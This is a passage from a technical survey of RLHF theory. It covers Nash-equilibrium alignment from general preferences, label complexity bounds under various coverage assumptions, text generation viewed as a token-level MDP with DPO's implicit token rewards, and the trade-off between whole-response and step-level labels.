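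| Online IPO (Tiapkin and colleagues) | Constant factor per step, with exact gradients | Depends on the parameters | A strong enough penalty |
| Proximal point (Tiapkin and colleagues) | Convergence for any penalty strength | Depends on the inner loop | A saved policy and an inner loop |
| EGPO (Zhou and colleagues) | (1 − s/η)^T | 360 | Uniform pairs, and s below about 1/(2N) |
| Mirror descent (Koriyama and Liang) | (1 + 1/D²)^(−T) | 50 | An estimate of D, and sampling from a mixture |

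These bounds are on the number of updates, not the number of labels. If the win rates in each update are noisy estimates, EGPO's error stops falling once it reaches a level proportional to η times the noise variance.

A method without a penalty can also converge quickly. Chen (2025) proves in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* that optimistic multiplicative weights, a standard algorithm for games, reaches the unpenalised equilibrium at a geometric rate after an initial period. The proof assumes an equilibrium that gives every response a nonzero probability. This assumption suits a short list of candidate responses better than the set of all possible text, which includes countless responses that no good policy would give.

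For each prompt, *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) draws a short list of N responses from the reference policy, compares them with one another, and solves the game among them by linear programming or self-play. This avoids training, but a list of 32 responses has 496 pairs to compare for every prompt. A good response that the reference policy rarely produces will usually be missing from the list.

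Experiments with language models support the use of a moving opponent. Munos and colleagues trained summarisation models and used a larger model, PaLM 2, to judge the results. A policy trained only to beat the starting model did so 94% of the time, but won only 15% of comparisons with a conventional RLHF model. The Nash-MD variant whose opponent was closest to the current policy won 60% of its comparisons with the RLHF model. The RLHF model was trained with a separate reward model that may have been less accurate, so this result doesn't show that the game is a better objective. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, EGPO beat the reference model 77% of the time and Nash-MD beat it 73% of the time, according to the same preference model that supplied the training signal.

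### Is the Nash policy the right target?

Without a penalty, the Nash policy is a von Neumann winner: no rival beats it more than half the time on average. With a penalty, a rival can win more often, but only by drifting further from the reference policy:

P(ν beats π*) ≤ 1/2 + (1/η) [KL(ν‖π0) − KL(π*‖π0)].

This explains how always answering with C could win 61% of comparisons at η = 1. A policy trained on a fitted reward has no such protection: if the penalty is very weak, the rewards fitted earlier (0, −0.90 and 0.13) lead it to choose C every time, and it then loses to B 80% of the time.

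Munos and colleagues also argue that the Nash policy represents diverse preferences better. In their example, three groups of nearly equal size disagree in a cycle. A small change in group sizes makes an unpenalised reward-based policy switch completely from one response to another, while the Nash policy barely changes. An ordinary KL penalty makes this contrast much weaker. For example, if one group is smaller by one percentage point and the reference policy is uniform, the reward-based policy at η = 10 gives the three responses probabilities of about 0.37, 0.30 and 0.33.

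The Nash policy does not always preserve diversity either. Liu and colleagues prove that, without a penalty or ties, it mixes several responses only if no single response beats all the others. If one does, the policy always gives that response, even if it is preferred to each of the others only 51% of the time.

A majority with mild preferences can therefore override a minority with strong ones. Suppose people rate responses between 0 and 1, and their log-odds of choosing one over another are five times the difference in rating. If 60% of people rate A at 0.4 and B at 0, and 40% rate A at 0 and B at 1, A wins 53% of comparisons. The unpenalised Nash policy always gives A, even though A's average rating is 0.24 and B's is 0.40.

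The reply is that comparisons hide how strongly people feel, so every method has this problem. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the problem by the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average rating and the average rating under the learned policy. When each person gives one comparison and choices are as sharp as in this example, no method can guarantee a ratio below about 2.5. The Nash policy achieves this ratio for any reference policy and any bound on the KL divergence. Under such a bound, the ratio for reward-based RLHF can grow exponentially with the sharpness of people's choices.

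That guarantee concerns the whole population, and the minority in the example still gets nothing it values. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) let the policy depend on which groups a user belongs to, and give a guarantee for every group at once, in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*. In the example, if the groups are known, each person can get their favourite response, and the average rating rises to 0.64. In an experiment with people's ratings of four coffees, the ratio for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for the ordinary Nash policy. The method requires the developer to name the groups in advance and to know each user's membership, and small groups need many more comparisons.

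Another objection is that the result depends on π0. The three responses in the cycle have equal merit, yet at η = 1 the Nash policy uses A more than five times as often as C, only because the reference policy did. The Gibbs policy of a reward depends on π0 in the same way, and Ye and colleagues defend the penalty in both problems on the grounds that estimates are reliable only near the training data. Weakening the penalty reduces the dependence, as the row for η = 100 shows, but gives less protection against unreliable estimates.

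Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, object to using an average win rate, because a response that some people love and others hate can have the same average as one that everybody finds acceptable. They replace the average with a measure that gives more weight to bad outcomes, by an amount the developer must choose, and prove that the game still has a unique equilibrium in which both players use the same policy. In their experiments, this improved safety without a statistically significant drop in the win rate.

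Koriyama and Liang consider the game too pessimistic because it prepares the policy for an adversary that users may never meet. They propose a Markov chain that repeatedly replaces the current response with one that people tend to prefer to it. In the three-group cycle with a uniform reference policy, a user who keeps sampling from the Nash policy needs three attempts on average to get their favourite response, compared with two for a chain that always moves to the response the majority prefers. When preferences are close to what a reward could produce, the chain's long-run distribution and the Nash policy are nearly identical, so the choice between them matters mainly when cycles are strong.

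## How many comparisons it takes to learn the game

The solvers in the previous section assume the preference function is known, but a developer has only labels. Ye and colleagues separate the optimisation question of computing a known game's equilibrium from the statistical question of learning an unknown game from labels. To study the statistical question alone, they assume an oracle that returns the exact regularised Nash policy for any preference function. Most later work does the same, so the bounds below count labels and ignore computing time.

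The learner searches N candidate preference functions, one of which is the true function P*. As before, ε is the most that a rival can gain over 1/2 against the learned policy.

### A fixed dataset and the worst plausible preferences

With n comparisons and no way to get more, Ye and colleagues use a form of pessimism:

1. Fit a preference function P̂ by maximum likelihood.
2. Keep every candidate whose squared differences from P̂, summed over the dataset, come to at most log(N/δ). With high probability, P* is among them.
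3. For each policy, find the lowest regularised payoff it could receive, over all the remaining candidates and all opponents.
4. Output the policy π̂ for which this lowest payoff is highest.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the result satisfies

ε ≤ 4 √(2C log(N/δ) / n),

where C is a coverage coefficient. The proof is short. Because P* is one of the remaining candidates, the lowest payoff computed for π̂ is no higher than its true lowest payoff. It is also at least as high as the one computed for the Nash policy π*. The loss is therefore at most the amount by which π*'s computed payoff falls below 1/2. Let P and ν be the candidate and the opponent that produce this payoff. In the true game π* scores at least 1/2 against ν, so

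ε ≤ P*(π* beats ν) − P(π* beats ν).

The only error that matters is the one in the win rate of π* against ν. Because ν depends on the data and could be any policy, C is the largest ratio, over all opponents, of this error squared to the mean squared error on the data. With a million candidates and δ = 0.01, guaranteeing ε = 0.05 takes about 236,000 × C comparisons.

### Why the data must cover every opponent

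When learning from rewards, a pessimistic learner needs data only on the optimal policy's responses. In a preference game, data on the Nash policy's responses is not enough, even when there are only two possible responses. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time and the penalty is negligible. The Nash policy always gives A, so a dataset drawn from it compares A only with itself, and every label is a fair coin flip. The data would look the same if B beat A 90% of the time and the Nash policy always gave B. A learner that wrongly chooses B wins 10% of its comparisons with A. A pessimistic learner mixes A and B equally and still wins only 30% of its comparisons with A.

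If the learner had ratings of A instead, it would know A's value regardless of B's and could safely settle for A. But in the game, whether A is a good choice depends on how it does against B, so some labels must compare the two.

A penalty makes the problem less extreme. At η = 10 with a uniform reference policy, the Nash policy outputs A 98.2% of the time, so 3.5% of pairs drawn from it compare A with B. A learner that gets the direction of the preference wrong has a suboptimality of 0.39, compared with 0.13 for the untrained policy. Pairs drawn from the reference policy are far more useful, since half of them compare A with B.

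The data need to compare the Nash policy's responses with every alternative, but not the alternatives with one another. This condition is called unilateral coverage. If there are 100 responses and the Nash policy uses one, 99 of the 4,950 possible pairs are enough. When preferences form a strong cycle, the Nash policy uses several responses, so the data must cover more pairs. Cui and Du showed that offline learning in two-player zero-sum games requires unilateral coverage, as Zhang, Chen and Jiang explain in *Beyond Pessimism* (2026). Ye and colleagues doubt that any fixed dataset meets this condition for a language model, because trained policies drift too far from the one that produced the data.

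### Collecting new labels with an enhancer

Their online algorithm adapts Xiong and colleagues' main policy and enhancer to the game, again with T batches of m comparisons. The main policy is now the Nash policy of the current estimate, and the enhancer is the policy whose win rate against the main policy is most uncertain, given the data so far.

The theorem sets T to at least twice the eluder dimension d_E, measured here on pairs of policies. The squared uncertainties, each capped at 1, sum to at most d_E, so in at least one batch the value is 1/2 or less. In that batch no opponent's win rate against the main policy can be badly wrong unless the estimate also fits past data badly. The batch size

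m = 18T log(2TN/δ) / ε²

makes the remaining error small enough. The total is mT, or about d_E² log N / ε² without constants and smaller logarithms. With d_E = 50, a million candidates, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, that means 100 batches of 4.3 million comparisons each.

The batches could probably be smaller by a factor of about T, because the usual guarantee for maximum likelihood bounds the squared errors summed over all past comparisons. The number of comparisons would still grow as 1/ε², as it does without a penalty.

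### The learned policy and its true best response

For rewards, the KL penalty improves the rate to 1/ε because the loss is proportional to the squared error. Extending this to games is harder because the loss of a learned policy depends on its strongest rival, which depends on both the learned policy and the true preferences.

Let π̂ be the Nash policy of the estimate P̂, and let ν be the true best response to π̂. Then

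π̂(a) ∝ π0(a) exp(η P̂(a beats π̂)),

ν(a) ∝ π0(a) exp(η P*(a beats π̂)).

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* handles the mismatch between π̂ and ν by comparing estimated win rates against π̂ with true win rates against ν. This produces two errors: the error in P̂ itself, and the change in win rates when the opponent changes from π̂ to ν. The change of opponent is itself caused by the error in P̂ and is proportional to η, so after squaring it adds a term with η³. The proof also replaces several policies by the reference policy, at a cost of up to e^η each time. The resulting regret is of order

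(η e^(3η) + η³ e^(9η)) d_E log(NT/δ).

This was the first logarithmic regret bound for general preferences. Earlier results by Ye and colleagues imply only √T regret. The algorithm uses the same greedy sampling as for rewards, but replaces the Gibbs policy of the fitted reward with the Nash policy of the fitted preferences. However, the bound's second term is already 400 times the first at η = 1.

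Wang and colleagues remove it by working directly with the KL divergence between π̂ and ν. Both formulas above have the same opponent, π̂. With that opponent fixed, P*(a beats π̂) acts as a true reward and P̂(a beats π̂) as an estimated one. The suboptimality is (1/η) KL(π̂‖ν), exactly the loss from using the wrong reward, so the error enters only as a square. Their inequality is

ε ≤ 2η e^η E[(P̂(a1 beats a2) − P*(a1 beats a2))²], with a1 from π̂ and a2 from π0.

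Greedy sampling collects just such pairs. Replacing π̂ by the policies of past rounds costs another e^(2η), and the regret becomes

η e^(3η) log T log(NT/δ),

with no eluder dimension. The same inequality also gives a bound of order η e^η d_E log(NT/δ), which is better when d_E is small.

Their optimistic counterpart, GP-UCB, has regret of order min(η d_E, √(d_E T)), up to logarithmic factors. The greedy bound that doesn't depend on d_E is smaller than the η d_E bound when d_E exceeds e^(3η) log T. Over a million rounds, the eluder dimension d_E must be above about 280 at η = 1 and 5,600 at η = 2, compared with 102 and 754 under the Bradley–Terry model.

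The simulation in the 2025 paper gave much the same result with general preferences as with rewards. Ye and colleagues' enhancer was too hard to compute, so the optimistic method drew one or three candidates from the current policy and used the winner as the second response. With a single candidate, this amounts to self-play without optimism, so the experiment provides little evidence about deliberate exploration.

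For a fixed dataset, the same paper fits P̂ and outputs its Nash policy, without pessimism. The theorem requires

n ≥ 8η (e^(2η) + 4η² e^(8η)) C log(N/δ) / ε,

where C measures how well the data cover pairs of responses from the reference policy. If both responses come from that policy, C = 1. With a million candidates, δ = 0.01, η = 1 and ε = 0.01, this is 176 million comparisons. Applying the inequality of Wang and colleagues to the same estimate leaves only the first term in the bracket, which brings the figure down to about 110,000. At η = 10 even that term is 485 million, so the bound is useful only under a strong penalty.

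### Bilinear preferences and other penalties

The factors of e^η come from bounding how far a Gibbs policy can move from the reference policy. Lee and colleagues (2026) avoid them by assuming more about the preferences. In their generalised bilinear model, each response has d known features φ(a), and

P(a1 beats a2) = σ(φ(a1)ᵀ Θ φ(a2)).

The unknown matrix Θ is skew-symmetric (Θᵀ = −Θ), so swapping the responses reverses the sign of the log-odds, as it should. The model can represent cycles. For example, if A, B and C have unit feature vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and Θ has entries 1.6 and −1.6 off the diagonal, each response beats the next 80% of the time. The model also includes linear rewards if a constant feature is added to every response.

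Their proof uses the symmetry of the game. If both players use π̂, the win rate is 1/2 under the true preferences and under the estimate, so the error is zero. An error can cause a loss only to the extent that the best response ν differs from π̂. Let e be the size of the error, D the total difference between the two policies' probabilities, and X the loss. Leaving out a smaller term,

X ≤ eD.

The penalty makes the rival's objective curved, which gives D² ≤ 2ηX. Combining the two inequalities gives X ≤ 2ηe². The argument needs only a strongly convex penalty, so it also covers the chi-squared divergence. The bound has no factor exponential in η, such as e^(3η), which is about 10¹³ at η = 10.

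In exchange, the learner needs a policy whose responses vary in every feature direction, from which it draws the second response of each pair. Let C_min be the smallest eigenvalue of the average of φφᵀ under that policy. It is at most 1/d. Greedy sampling then has regret of order

min( η d⁴ (log T)² / C_min, d² √(T/C_min) log T ),

leaving out a factor for the slope of the sigmoid. For d = 100 and the best possible C_min, the quantity d⁴/C_min is already 10¹⁰.

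A second algorithm does better when Θ has a low rank, 2r. It explores for a fixed number of rounds, estimates Θ with a penalty that favours low rank, and then uses the resulting Nash policy for all remaining rounds. Its regret is of order √(ηrT)/C_min². The square root arises because the responses users see during exploration count towards the regret. If only the final policy matters, the same analysis implies that about ηr/(C_min⁴ ε) comparisons are enough, which is again a 1/ε rate. The formula does not contain d, but 1/C_min⁴ is at least d⁴, or 10⁸ in this example.

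Lee and colleagues argue that developers can get varied responses by using several models or sampling temperatures. Doing so makes the texts differ, but the theorem requires the responses to vary in every feature that affects preferences, which is harder to check.

### How regularisation can replace pessimism

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* had shown that offline learning can do without pessimism when the penalty is strong. Zhang and colleagues remove the exponential dependence on η under unilateral coverage. They treat each label as a noisy payoff, fit the payoff function by least squares and output the Nash policy of the estimate. Payoffs lie between −1 and 1, so win probabilities minus 1/2 fit without a change in η. The duality gap, which is twice ε when both players use the same policy, is at most of order

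(η + η³) C log(N/δ) / n.

The central step of the proof shows that the equilibrium is stable under payoff errors. For a given prompt, let ℰ be the largest error in any response's average payoff against the Nash policy. Then the probabilities in π̂ and π*, summed over both players, differ by at most 2ηℰ. The payoff errors when both players deviate from π* cancel, because any error that favours one player hurts the other equally. This leaves only errors against the Nash policy, which unilateral coverage controls.

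The penalty can limit the loss caused by errors in estimated win rates. Suppose the reference policy nearly always gives A, and A beats both B and C 51% of the time. The data contain many comparisons with A but hardly any between B and C. Suppose also that C always beats B, but the learner estimates that B beats C, and that B beats A 51% of the time. Without a penalty, the learner switches to B completely and loses every comparison with C. Pessimism would prevent the switch by allowing for the possibility that B is weak against C. A strong enough penalty prevents it too, because a two-point error in B's win rate against A then changes the policy only slightly. B stays rare, so its result against C hardly matters.

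The result, however, depends partly on the coverage condition, which requires reliable data on every response against the Nash policy, including responses that no good policy would use. A reward learner with all responses covered doesn't need pessimism for a fast rate either. The result therefore doesn't show that a KL penalty protects a language model against responses missing from its data, and the counterexample of Huang and colleagues still applies when the penalty is weak.

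The η³ factor also limits the gain. Ignoring constants, the new bound is smaller than the pessimistic 1/ε² bound only when ε is below about 1/η³, or 0.001 at η = 10. For rewards, the corresponding threshold was 1/η, or 0.1. Zhang and colleagues also analyse self-play on the estimated game, which adds an error of order η/√T after T updates. With the constants in their proof, bringing this error below 0.01 at η = 10 would take more than 500 million updates.

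Unilateral coverage has another drawback: nobody can check it without knowing the Nash policy. Chen and Zhang proposed a checkable version in *Fast Rates in α-Potential Games via Regularized Mirror Descent* (2026). The data must cover every case in which one player deviates while the others follow the known reference policy. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization*, apply this condition to games with k players, where one player's gain need not be another's loss. They again fit the payoffs and take the regularised Nash equilibrium of the estimate, and the total gain available to deviating players is of order

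kη e^(kη) C log(N/δ) / n.

The proof compares the payoff a player expects with the payoff available from deviating. An error in the estimated payoff enters this comparison twice, with opposite signs. Because players choose independently in a Nash equilibrium, the two terms are averages over the same distribution and cancel, leaving only squared errors. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, a shared signal may coordinate the players, so the two averages differ and the rate falls back to 1/√n. Chen and Zhang conclude that the fast rate depends on independence, not on the zero-sum structure.

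For free text, this condition is easy to check but discouraging. If both responses come from the reference policy, C is at least the number of possible responses, because a deviating player may choose any one of them. The greedy analysis has C = 1 for the same data. It only has to cover Gibbs policies, which never make a response more than e^η times as likely as it is under the reference policy.

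### What generality costs

The table converts regret into comparisons by dividing by T. It leaves out constants and all logarithms except log N. C stands for each source's own coverage coefficient.

| Source | Feedback and regime | Main assumption | Comparisons for suboptimality ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | General preferences, offline, pessimistic | Nash policy covered against every opponent | C log N / ε² |
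| Ye and colleagues | General preferences, online, with an enhancer | Small eluder dimension | d_E² log N / ε² |
| *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* | General preferences, offline, greedy | Reference policy covered | (η e^(2η) + η³ e^(8η)) C log N / ε |
| Wang and colleagues | General preferences, online, greedy | Strong penalty | η e^(3η) log N / ε |
| Wang and colleagues | General preferences, online, optimistic | Small eluder dimension | η d_E log N / ε, or d_E log N / ε² if smaller |
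| Lee and colleagues | Bilinear preferences, online, greedy | Varied features | η d⁴ / (C_min ε), or d⁴ / (C_min ε²) if smaller |
| Zhang and colleagues | Noisy payoffs, offline, no pessimism | Nash policy covered against every opponent | (η + η³) C log N / ε |
| Chen and Zhang | Noisy payoffs, k players, offline, no pessimism | Reference policy covered against every opponent | kη e^(kη) C log N / ε |
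| Wang and colleagues | Bradley–Terry comparisons, online, greedy | A reward exists, strong penalty | η e^(2η) log N / ε |

Dropping the Bradley–Terry model does not change the 1/ε rate, and no method can improve on that rate in the worst case. With two responses per prompt, the best response is the same against every opponent, so the game becomes a reward problem. The hard problem that Zhao and colleagues used for rewards therefore gives the same lower bound for the game, up to constants.

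The greedy bound contains a factor of e^(2η) for rewards and e^(3η) for win rates. Their ratio at equal η, e^η, understates the difference because η = 1 for rewards corresponds to roughly η = 4 for win rates, as explained earlier. At those values, the factors are about 7.4 for rewards and 163,000 for win rates.

A general preference function also has more parameters to learn than a reward function. If 100 responses to a prompt have unrelated rewards, 99 reward differences determine all the preferences, whereas a general preference function has 4,950 separate win rates. The counts are the same for a linear reward with d = 100 parameters and a full bilinear preference model, which has d(d − 1)/2 = 4,950. Since log N grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, the bounds for general preferences require about 50 times as many labels at the same η.

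With general preferences, the payoff is the win probability itself, so the learner doesn't have to convert probabilities into rewards. This removes the factor that grows exponentially with the reward range, except in the bilinear model, where the learner still has to recover Θ through the sigmoid. With a fixed dataset, this statistical advantage may matter less than the wider coverage the game requires.

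## Responses as sequences of tokens: when the bandit result still applies

In the bounds so far, a response is one action, but a language model generates one token at a time, and PPO also trains it token by token. The bounds still apply to such a model with no extra factor for response length, though some of the quantities in them can become enormous.

### Text generation as a Markov decision process

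A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of states, actions, a transition rule, rewards and a horizon H (the number of steps). At each step the learner sees the current state, picks an action and receives a reward that depends on both. The transition rule gives the probability of each next state based only on the current state and action.

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, and Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *DPO Meets PPO*, both describe text generation in this way. The state s_h is the prompt x followed by the tokens so far, w_1 to w_{h−1}. The action is the next token w_h, and the transition simply appends it, so nothing about it is random or unknown. The regularised value charges the KL penalty at every token:

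J(π) = E_π [ Σ_h r(s_h, w_h) − (1/η) Σ_h log( π(w_h|s_h) / π0(w_h|s_h) ) ].

The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so the logarithms add up to log(π(a|x)/π0(a|x)). Averaging over responses gives the chain rule for KL divergence:

KL(π‖π0 | x) = E_π [ Σ_h KL(π‖π0 | s_h) ].

If the reward is r(x,a) at the last token and zero before it, J equals the regularised value of the bandit problem. The two problems also have the same policies, because any distribution over whole responses factors into next-token distributions. A policy with suboptimality ε in the bandit problem therefore has suboptimality ε in the MDP, and learning it takes the same number of comparisons. According to Zhong and colleagues, open-source versions of PPO use this arrangement, with the learned reward on the last token and a KL penalty on every token.

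The equality still holds when earlier tokens also receive rewards. The text determines every state, so the sum of the rewards is still a function of the prompt and response. The equality fails when transitions are random, for example when a user replies unpredictably.

### Two tokens from a vocabulary of two

Suppose every response consists of two tokens, each either 0 or 1. The reference policy chooses 0 as the first token with probability 80%. After a 0, it chooses either token with equal probability, and after a 1, it chooses 0 with probability 90%.

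| Response | Reference policy | Reward | Gibbs policy, η = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0.40 | 0.2 | 0.151 |
| 01 | 0.40 | 0.4 | 0.411 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.025 |
| 11 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.413 |

A model that writes one token at a time can produce the last column exactly. It starts with 1 in 43.8% of cases and writes another 1 next in 94.3% of those, so 41.3% of all responses start with two 1s.

The KL divergence from the reference policy is 1.06 when computed over whole responses. When computed token by token, the first token contributes 0.14 and the second contributes 0.92 on average (0.11 after a 0 and 1.96 after a 1), which also adds up to 1.06. The policy's regularised value is therefore 0.395 in both cases.

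### What the equality hides

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 responses of 100 tokens, so a bound is useful only if it depends on features or candidate rewards rather than on the number of responses.

Probability ratios multiply across tokens. If training makes each of 500 tokens 10% likelier, the whole response becomes about 5 × 10^20 times likelier. When the reward of the whole response lies between 0 and 1, a Gibbs policy's ratio to the reference policy is at most e^η, as shown earlier, which rules out such an increase at moderate η. But theorists who study MDPs often let the reward reach 1 at every step, so the total over H steps can reach H and the limit becomes e^(ηH). A bandit bound applied to text therefore depends on the range of the total reward.

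The allowed error per token is also small. Liu states a version of the earlier identity for MDPs, in which a policy's suboptimality is 1/η times the KL divergence between its distribution over whole trajectories and the optimal policy's. At η = 10, a suboptimality of at most 0.01 requires a total divergence of at most 0.1, or an average of 0.0002 per token over 500 tokens.

The assumption that training reaches the Gibbs policy exactly also becomes harder to satisfy. For a short list of responses, computing that policy takes one multiplication per response and a division by Z(x). For text, the probability of each token depends on the values of all possible continuations. Computing it can be hard even when checking a finished response is easy. For example, suppose the tokens assign true or false to the variables of a logical formula, the reference policy picks assignments uniformly at random,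 and the reward is 1 if the assignment satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise. If a fraction p of assignments satisfies it, Z(x) = 1 + (e^η − 1)p. Computing Z(x) exactly would therefore give the number of satisfying assignments, which computer scientists believe no efficient algorithm can do in general.

Rejection sampling, which SpannerSampling uses, avoids computing Z(x). If it keeps each of the reference policy's responses with probability exp(η(r − 1)), it needs e^η/Z(x) draws on average for each response it accepts. That is about 21 draws in the two-token example and can reach 22,000 at η = 10. PPO trains a model to produce such responses directly, but the model isn't guaranteed to reach the Gibbs policy.

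### Soft value functions and what DPO learns

The soft value V*(s) is the best regularised value obtainable from a partial response s onwards. It is zero after the last token, and earlier values follow by working backwards. Writing s′ for the text s with the token w appended,

Q*(s,w) = r(s,w) + V*(s′),

V*(s) = (1/η) log Σ_w π0(w|s) exp(η Q*(s,w)).

The optimal policy is π*(w|s) = π0(w|s) exp(η [Q*(s,w) − V*(s)]), which is the Gibbs formula with Q* as the reward for the next token.

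In the two-token example, the soft value is 0.395 before the first token, 0.324 after a 0 and 0.551 after a 1. Under the reference policy, responses that start with 1 have an average reward of only 0.1, compared with 0.3 for those that start with 0. A 1 still has the higher soft value because the optimal policy nearly always follows it with another 1.

Rafailov and colleagues include the term (1/η) log π0 in Q*. With that convention, the scores from which a language model computes its next-token probabilities are a soft Q-function for some reward. To see which one DPO learns, rearrange the formulas above:

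(1/η) log( π*(w|s)/π0(w|s) ) = r(s,w) + V*(s′) − V*(s).

Adding these terms over a response cancels the intermediate values and leaves r(x,a) − V*(x). Comparing two responses to the same prompt also cancels V*(x), which gives the ordinary DPO objective. A policy that fits whole responses perfectly therefore also contains a value for every token. In the example, response 11 receives its reward only at the end, but the formula assigns 0.157 to the first token and 0.449 to the second.

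Rafailov and colleagues looked for this effect in a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained to summarise Reddit posts. In a correct summary of a job offer, they changed the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the position from entry level to management. The DPO model gave the altered tokens lower implicit rewards, while the rewards for most other tokens barely changed. This is encouraging, but it is a qualitative example.

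Whole-response labels identify only the total reward, not how it is divided among tokens. Moving reward from one token to another leaves every total unchanged, provided the amount moved depends only on the text so far. DPO selects one division by requiring next-token probabilities to sum to 1. The resulting token rewards are correct only if the totals are correct for every continuation, including those missing from the dataset.

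### What token-wise rewards add

If the learner could see a reward for every token, it might need far fewer attempts to find a good response. Zhong and colleagues show this for token rewards that are the log-probabilities of a strong language model with a vocabulary of A tokens. They assume the model gives at least one response a probability of A^(−ξ) or more.

A learner that sees only the total reward may have to try all A^H responses to find the best one, but with token rewards it needs at most A^(ξ+1) attempts. Once the probability of a partial response falls below A^(−ξ), no continuation can raise it, so the learner can discard every response that starts that way. For A = 10, H = 20 and ξ = 3, the maximum number of attempts falls from 10^20 to 10^4.

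The argument depends on token rewards that are never positive and that the learner can observe, which human comparisons of whole responses do not provide. For such comparisons, Zhong and colleagues prove an offline guarantee for linear rewards much like that of Xiong and colleagues, except that their bound sums a separate uncertainty for each token. By the triangle inequality, this sum is never smaller than the uncertainty of the response's total features, so treating the response as one action gives at least as good a bound.

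The practical method, Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), takes token rewards from a DPO model, adds a small reward model's score at the end of the response, and trains with PPO. On AlpacaEval 2, with a correction for length, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model scored 27.0 with RTO, 19.5 with PPO and 17.4 with DPO. RTO also matched PPO's performance with an eighth of the data.

These gains probably come from easier optimisation, from combining two reward models, or from both. They aren't evidence that token rewards contain more information about preferences, because the DPO model learned its rewards from whole-response comparisons. If that model were exact, its token rewards would also lead to the same optimal policy as the original reward, since their total for each response differs from the original reward only by V*(x).

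### Labels for whole responses or for every step

Labelling every step of a solution costs more than labelling only the final answer, so step labels are worthwhile only if they save enough data. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) compared the two on mathematics problems, training reward models on between 1 and 200 solutions per problem and using each model to choose the best of 500 new solutions. The models trained on step labels did better at every dataset size. But the comparison fixed the number of solutions, not the number of labels, and a solution with ten steps supplies ten step labels but only one for its final answer.

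Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, ask whether whole-trajectory labels are fundamentally worse. Their learner has n trajectories, each labelled only with its total reward, which lies between 0 and 1. It fits a reward for each step by least squares on the totals, then gives these step rewards to any offline algorithm. If the true reward is in the class R, the error in a policy's estimated value is at most of order

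H^(3/2) √( C_sa log(|R|/δ) / n ).

Here C_sa compares how likely the policy is to reach a given state and take a given action with how likely the data-collecting policy is to do the same. It is the largest such ratio over all states and actions. Learning from step labels requires the same kind of coverage, so using whole-trajectory labels instead increases the number of samples needed by at most a polynomial factor in H. The simplest version of the method needs this coverage for every policy the algorithm might output, while a pessimistic version needs it only for the optimal policy.

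Step-level coverage is enough because the Markov property limits how errors at different steps can cancel. Without that limit, a fitted reward could be too high at one step and too low at a later one, so that every total in the data is right but a new policy encounters only the first error. Once the state is known, what happened before it is independent of what follows. If different routes to a common state had different errors, the errors in the totals would vary too, and the mistake would show up in the labels.

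The saving in coverage can be exponential in the number of steps. Suppose a task has ten steps with two actions each, the state records only the step number, and the data come from uniformly random actions. For a policy that always takes a fixed sequence of actions, C_sa is 2, whereas the ratio for whole trajectories is 1,024.

Jia and colleagues point out that this advantage disappears for text. The state contains all previous tokens, so covering the last state and action means covering the whole response. Their theorem then doesn't improve on the bandit analysis, which avoids the theorem's factor of H^(3/2).

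In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) study whole-trajectory labels when only the state's coverage matters. They let each step's reward reach 1 and prove that order H⁴C_sa/ε² trajectories are enough, where C_sa now concerns only the optimal policy. A lower bound matches this in H and ε, even with deterministic transitions and C_sa at most 2. The known lower bound for step labels is H³/ε², so whole-trajectory labels require a factor of H more trajectories.

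A rough calculation explains the H⁴. A label with a range of H can have noise of order H, so detecting a reward gap g at each step takes about H²/g² trajectories. Choosing wrongly at H steps lowers the total reward by Hg. Setting this loss equal to ε gives g = ε/H, and the number of trajectories becomes H⁴/ε². If the label's noise were only the sum of independent noise at each step, it would be of order √H and the number would fall to H³/ε².

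Ren and Xie obtain the same dependence on H and ε for comparisons, apart from the usual Bradley–Terry factor for the range of the total reward. This factor matters if the range really is H.

In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) find that learning from total rewards requires a similar number of extra samples when the learner collects its own data. With total rewards between 0 and 1, their algorithm needs on the order of C_cov d H³/ε² trajectories, where C_cov is the coverability used in the analysis of XPO and d measures the size of the function classes. This is within a factor of about H of the bound for step labels. When transitions are deterministic, as in text generation, a simpler algorithm fits a value function directly to the total rewards, using the same cancellation of intermediate values as DPO.

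The two kinds of label are not always close. The table lists three cases where step labels have an exponential advantage.

| Problem | Whole-trajectory labels | Step labels |
|---|---|---|
| Success requires the right choice at all H steps (Ren and Xie) | At least order 2^H | One trajectory, if each step has two choices |
| Two steps, with a nonlinear reward in d features (Chen and colleagues) | At least e^(cd), for a constant c | d²/ε² |
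| One correct response of N tokens, from a vocabulary of k | Up to order k^N | Order Nk |

In the first case the objective is a product of step rewards, so the theorem about sums does not apply. With 20 steps and random data, about one trajectory in a million succeeds, so nearly all labels are identical. If the state were the full text, as it is for a language model, C_sa would be about 2^20, and the bandit bound would already reflect the difficulty.

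The last row, from *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026), leaves out terms for the target accuracy and for how clearly the model's features separate correct tokens from wrong ones. The large figure applies when the reference model does no better than random guessing on too many prompts. A step label tells the learner whether the text so far is correct, so the learner can search for one token at a time. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu describe the barrier as computational rather than statistical, because the queries can go to a learned reward model instead of human labellers. They also compared Qwen3-8B with its base version on 500 mathematics problems. Qwen3-8B did better over most of the difficulty range, but both models had an estimated success probability of zero on the hardest problems.

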